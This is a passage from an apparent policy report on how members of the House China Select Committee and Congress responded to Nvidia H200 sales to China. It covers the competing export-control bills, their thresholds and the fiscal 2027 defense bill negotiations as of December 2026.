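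He may instead have meant the gap between the chip for sale and the best American one. The administration put that gap at 18 months for the H200, which also falls short of two years. Or he may have meant the American lead over China's own chips. The House members' January letter cited a projection that China would not match the H200 until 2028, four years after its release, so the H200 would pass easily. But Khanna had ruled out Blackwells, which are even further ahead of Chinese chips, so he probably didn't mean this.

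Moolenaar rejected selling older chips. He replied that Chinese AI companies were training models on American chips and "then giving these models to the PLA," and that the military would exploit advanced chips "including Hoppers." Khanna's rule, at least as he described it to reporters, had no limit on quantity, unlike Moolenaar's August 2025 proposal. A large enough order of two-year-old chips could satisfy the rule and still produce the gain in total computing power that Moolenaar feared.

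On the H200, the committee's top Democrat had moved closer to Trump's position than its Republican chairman was. On other subjects, the parties were divided as usual. At the same hearing, Khanna called Trump's Taiwan policy unclear and inconsistent, and he told reporters that Democrats were now criticizing the administration as well as the Chinese Communist Party. He and Moolenaar still worked together on some matters, including a joint letter urging action against Futurewei, a Huawei-controlled company in the United States.

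### What the Democrats did in 2026

A week before that hearing, on February 4, Khanna had opened an inquiry into whether conflicts of interest were influencing US policy on China. He asked World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump, for records of a reported $500 million investment from the royal family of the United Arab Emirates. Sandmark's *US Democrats Seek Answers on Reported $500mn UAE Investment* (2026) reported that Khanna's letter also raised questions about export controls on AI chips to China, but the inquiry focused on the Emirati investment, not Nvidia's H200 sales. As a member of the minority, Khanna could not compel the company to answer.

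Chips came up more directly on May 13, the day before Trump met Xi in Beijing, when seven committee Democrats set out their priorities. The Office of Rep. Carson's *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026) gives each member's views separately. Krishnamoorthi said Trump must not trade away export controls. Tokuda wanted "a clear red line: we cannot give away our chips." André Carson of Indiana called for protecting America's advantage in AI and rebuilding its semiconductor production, but did not mention exports. Khanna discussed manufacturing jobs, human rights, fentanyl and Taiwan, but not chips. The change of ranking member had therefore changed the Democrats' leading voice on chips, but Krishnamoorthi and Tokuda still opposed concessions.

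By September Khanna had shifted his focus to the risk of humans losing control of AI. In a speech on the 21st, he called for US-China safeguards against it, and two days later he held a virtual hearing on an agreement between the two countries to pace AI development. On the day of the hearing, all eleven Democrats on the committee sent Trump a letter urging him to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi at the White House. The official summary of the letter in Select Committee Democrats' *Press Releases* (2026) does not mention chip sales, so the letter is weak evidence that the eleven agreed about them.

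### Will the committee survive?

The new Democratic majority will decide in January 2027 whether to renew the Select Committee. Moolenaar will lose the chairmanship either way. On November 9, he called for the committee to continue, describing the next two years as "a critical period" because of competition in AI and Chinese pressure on US allies. Khanna also wants to keep it.

Meeks, who is set to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee, is among those trying to bring the Select Committee's work under his committee, according to Newtalk's *民主黨重掌美國會 前白宮官員提5大建議籲保留美中委員會* (2026). Critics have long pointed out that the Select Committee has no jurisdiction and overlaps with other panels. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee* (2026), Rush Doshi, a former Biden White House official, and Michael Wessel call this "a fair critique" but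 still favor renewal because each standing committee sees only part of China policy. They want the Select Committee to spend more time on rebuilding American industry and finding ways to cooperate with China, including on AI.

If Democrats keep the committee, one of them will chair it. Khanna, the ranking member, is the obvious candidate, but party leaders have not announced a choice. Whether they keep the committee could affect chip policy. Closing it would leave more of the oversight to Meeks, who opposed the H200 sales outright and has promised to continue investigating Nvidia. Renewing it under Khanna would give the chair to someone who is open to selling China older chips.

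## What legislation followed, and what would it stop?

As of December 5, 2026, Congress had passed no law restricting H200 sales to China. Three export control bills were close to being added to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. The main one would ban stronger chips for 18 months but apparently leave H200 licenses available. Several earlier bills would have stopped or delayed the H200 sales.

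| Bill | Lead sponsor | Effect on H200 sales to China | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act | Krishnamoorthi (House) | Blocks each sale unless Congress votes for it | Introduced August 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (Senate), Moolenaar (House) | Delays sales while US buyers are waiting | Senate passed it in its fiscal 2026 NDAA; negotiators dropped it |
| Secure and Feasible Exports Act | Ricketts and Coons (Senate) | Blocks sales for at least 30 months | Introduced December 2025 |
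| Meeks bill | Meeks (House) | Blocks sales | Introduced December 2025 |
| AI Overwatch Act, House version | Mast (House) | Gives Congress 30 days to block a license | Committee approved it in January 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act, first Senate version | Banks (Senate) | Cancels licenses, halts new ones, then allows them on strict conditions | Introduced April 2026 |
| AI Overwatch Act, NDAA version | Banks (Senate) | Allows licenses on conditions | Expected in the fiscal 2027 NDAA |

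### What committee members proposed before the H200 decision

Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act on August 22, 2025, after Trump said he was open to selling China a weakened Blackwell. Ami Bera of California co-led the bill, and Tokuda was an original cosponsor. Any export of an advanced AI chip to China would have needed approval from the Commerce Department, following a review with defense, energy, diplomatic and intelligence officials, and then from Congress through a joint resolution. According to South Asian Herald's *Reps. Krishnamoorthi and Bera Introduce Bill to Block Advanced AI Chip Exports*, the only exceptions were for humanitarian purposes, US diplomatic posts in China, and repairs or replacements of chips exported lawfully. The law would have expired after three years.

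The bill would have covered the H200, whose TPP is more than six times the bill's limit of 2,400. The limits on TPP and memory bandwidth are just above the H20's figures, so the sponsors may have meant to stop anything stronger than the H20. But a separate limit on performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area) could have covered the H20 too. Each sale would have needed a vote in favor, so Congress could have blocked H200 sales by not voting on them.

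Moolenaar proposed a more flexible system the same week, in a letter to Lutnick that the House Select Committee on China summarized. Under his "rolling technical threshold", China could buy chips marginally better than the best it could make at scale, so the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. He also wanted to cap China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of America's.

The H200 would probably have failed the test for individual chips because it has 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which is more than a marginal improvement.

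The effect of the 10 percent cap depends on what it counts. The Institute for Progress put the US lead in existing AI supercomputers at about fivefold, which would leave China at 20 percent, already twice the limit. If the cap counted only chips made in 2026, there would be room for some sales. The institute's B30A study assumed that the United States would keep the equivalent of about 5.17 million B300s and that China would make 167,000. Converting the remaining allowance into H200s by TPP gives:

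(5,170,000 × 0.10 − 167,000) × 60,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1.3 million H200s

That is more than the roughly one million H200s that the January 2026 rule could allow. But if smugglers brought in as many chips as the institute assumed, the allowance would fall to about 280,000.

The third proposal was the GAIN AI Act. It would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding US orders before selling to China and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed the bill, and the Senate included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 NDAA in October 2025. Moolenaar unveiled the House version on October 30, hours after Trump met Xi, and called it "an America First Chip Policy in action", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by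 House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025).

The GAIN AI Act would probably have slowed the H200 sales without stopping them. Nvidia said there was no evidence that American buyers were getting high-end chips late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*. If that was true of the H200, Nvidia could have sold China the chips it already had in stock. Making more would have been harder to justify, since the Institute for Progress later found that new H200s would delay Blackwells for US customers. One version of the Senate text also said US policy should be to deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200 is above that threshold, but a statement of policy does not by itself oblige officials to refuse a license.

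Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported on December 3 that lawmakers had kept the measure out of the final defense bill. Nvidia and the White House had both opposed it, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Trump approved H200 sales to China on December 8.

The January rule kept the idea by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay US orders. Banks has claimed this as a success for his bill. But BIS can revise its own rule without Congress's approval, which it could not have done with a law.

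### The bills of December 2025

The day after the GAIN AI Act's defeat, senators led by Republican Pete Ricketts and Democrat Chris Coons proposed a simpler bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports Act. It would order the Commerce Department to halt licenses for chip sales to China, Russia and other adversaries for at least 30 months. The halt would cover any processor more powerful than those already approved for these countries, including chips from AMD and Google, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). At the time, that meant anything stronger than the H20. If Congress had passed the bill immediately, it would have blocked the H200 until about mid-2028.

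On December 18, Meeks responded more directly to Trump's announcement with a bill to ban sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200, to China. He led a group of 13 House Democrats, according to *House Democrats Introduce Bill to Ban US AI Chip Sales to China* (Roy, 2025). A bill backed only by the minority party had little chance of reaching the floor, but Meeks also cosponsored a bill from Brian Mast of Florida, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee.

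Mast's AI Overwatch Act would treat chip sales somewhat like arms sales. The government would have to notify Congress before licensing the sale of any chip at least as capable as the H20 to an adversary country, and Congress would have 30 days to review the sale, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Congress could then block it. The bill would also cancel existing licenses for these countries and ban general licenses, which approve a whole class of exports at once, according to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*. Besides Meeks, the cosponsors listed in FastDemocracy's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) include Kamlager-Dove and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican.

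Congress's power to block H200 sales would be limited. Under the arms sales procedure, Congress stops a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. If Mast's bill worked the same way, opponents of an H200 license would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale that Trump wanted. Under Krishnamoorthi's bill, supporters of the sale would have needed the votes to approve it.

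The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act with bipartisan support on January 21, 2026, eight days after BIS released its H200 rule. The approved text would also ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to The Star's *US lawmakers seek oversight of AI chip sales after Nvidia's China win* (2026). Trump was already withholding Blackwell chips, and the bill would require only a review of sales of the H200, which he had agreed to allow.

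### Moolenaar's 2026 bills and the new Commerce rules

In 2026 Moolenaar focused more on how Chinese companies could get computing power without importing chips. On June 2 he welcomed the administration's decision to block sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China. He argued in a statement from the House Select Committee on China that these companies remain subject to Chinese national security law wherever they operate.

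He said that his own SCALE Act would complement the decision by creating "a clear export control standard". That description would fit his rolling technical threshold, but he mentioned neither a performance limit nor a cap on China's total computing power. His statement is therefore weak evidence that the act would write the August 2025 proposal into law. The SCALE Act is not one of the three chip bills proposed for the defense bill.

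Later that month, Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a bill on Chinese companies' use of American cloud computing. It would make US cloud companies verify customers' identities and determine whether certain foreign entities are using US data centers to train AI models, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026). The bill would not affect H200 sales, but rented chips add to China's total computing power as much as imported ones do.

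The Commerce Department addressed rentals abroad on November 16 with a rule that put more scrutiny on AI chip sales to third-party data centers overseas and required licenses for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" and said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (House Select Committee on China, 2026, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*).

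He did not mention the H200 in either statement. The two Commerce measures restricted China's other ways of getting American chips but left the H200 licensing policy in place.

### The first Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act

Banks introduced a Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act on April 30, 2026, with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts as the Democratic co-lead. Ricketts and Tom Cotton of Arkansas were among the original cosponsors, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Senate version would have restricted H200 sales much more tightly than the version now headed for the defense bill.

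The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would ban sales to China of any data center chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, the same threshold BIS set in January. This would cover Blackwells, including the proposed B30A. The bill would also ban sales there of any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more, so Nvidia could not design a new chip for China that was even a third as powerful as the H200.

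The H200 is below the first limit and too old for the second, so the bill would allow licenses for it. But exporters would have to reapply, because the bill would cancel all existing licenses for such chips. BIS would have to deny every new application until 14 days after the Commerce Department sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the administration could have ended the freeze quickly or let it run for years.

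After the freeze, BIS would have to send Congress each proposed license at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days for those submitted around the August recess. Officials would have to name the buyer, state the quantity, and certify that the sale would not support China's military or reduce the supply of chips and memory for American customers.

They would also have to certify that the sale would not harm the US advantage in "total nationally installed processing power capacity". This requirement would write Moolenaar's argument about total computing power into law. Read strictly, it would rule out almost any large H200 sale, because every chip installed in China narrows the gap a little. Officials who wanted to approve a sale would presumably argue that a few thousand chips made no meaningful difference.

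Unlike the House bill, this text had no special procedure for a vote to block a license. Congress would have had 30 days to object, but would have needed to pass an ordinary law to stop the sale.

### The three bills in the fiscal 2027 defense bill

In July, Banks got a revised AI Overwatch Act into the manager's amendment to the Senate's defense bill. The amendment, a package of changes that senior senators had agreed on, also included two related bills, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The revised text shortened the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months, according to a news item reproduced in *Tech* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

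Banks's description suggests that the conditions on the H200 changed too. In a release reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), he said the Commerce Department would have to certify that exports of less advanced chips would not hurt US supply, divert factory capacity, break the rules on customers or give unauthorized users remote access. These requirements closely match the conditions in the January rule. He did not mention the test of total computing power, the cancellation of licenses or the freeze on new ones. He presented the bill as writing Trump's current controls into law.

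*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) similarly reports that the bill under negotiation in December would bar Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, while Washington could continue to license H200s case by case. Congress would get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, though it is unclear whether negotiators had restored a special vote like the one in Mast's bill or were only giving lawmakers advance notice. The package also included language from Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in overseas data centers. The final text had not been published as of December 4, so these terms could change.

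The other two bills do not restrict H200 sales, but they could greatly affect China's total computing power. Cotton's Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, and exporters would have to report diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The Institute for Progress estimates that smuggling sharply reduces the American lead, so effective tracking might matter more than any limit on licensed sales.

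Ricketts's MATCH Act covers the machines Chinese factories need to make their own chips. Allies would have 150 days to align their export controls with America's. If they did not, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies, such as the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators softened the rules on servicing, so companies would need US permission to maintain restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban. The bill would help keep Chinese chip production low, which Moolenaar's case assumes it will be.

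The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a group of industry associations that lobbied against the measures. In a September letter, the associations argued that tracking requirements would make foreign customers distrust American technology. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on ASML's behalf. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes the Chinese embassy as saying that disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest".

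In August, the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action urged House Republican leaders to keep the bills in the final defense bill, Semafor reported. By then, disputes unrelated to chips had stalled the Senate's defense bill. Democrats had voted against opening debate because of the bill's cost and their opposition to the Iran war, and the Senate postponed it until after the elections.

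On December 3, Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott of South Carolina signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Politico reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. He signed off shortly before opening a televised hearing on Nvidia's compliance with export controls. The scrutiny of the company had probably helped the bills.

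Trump does not appear to have said publicly whether he accepts the measures. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed them. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The reported compromise fits Bessent's position because it leaves the H200 available under conditions much like the existing ones. The main new limit on Trump would be that he could not offer Xi Blackwells in trade talks until about mid-2028.
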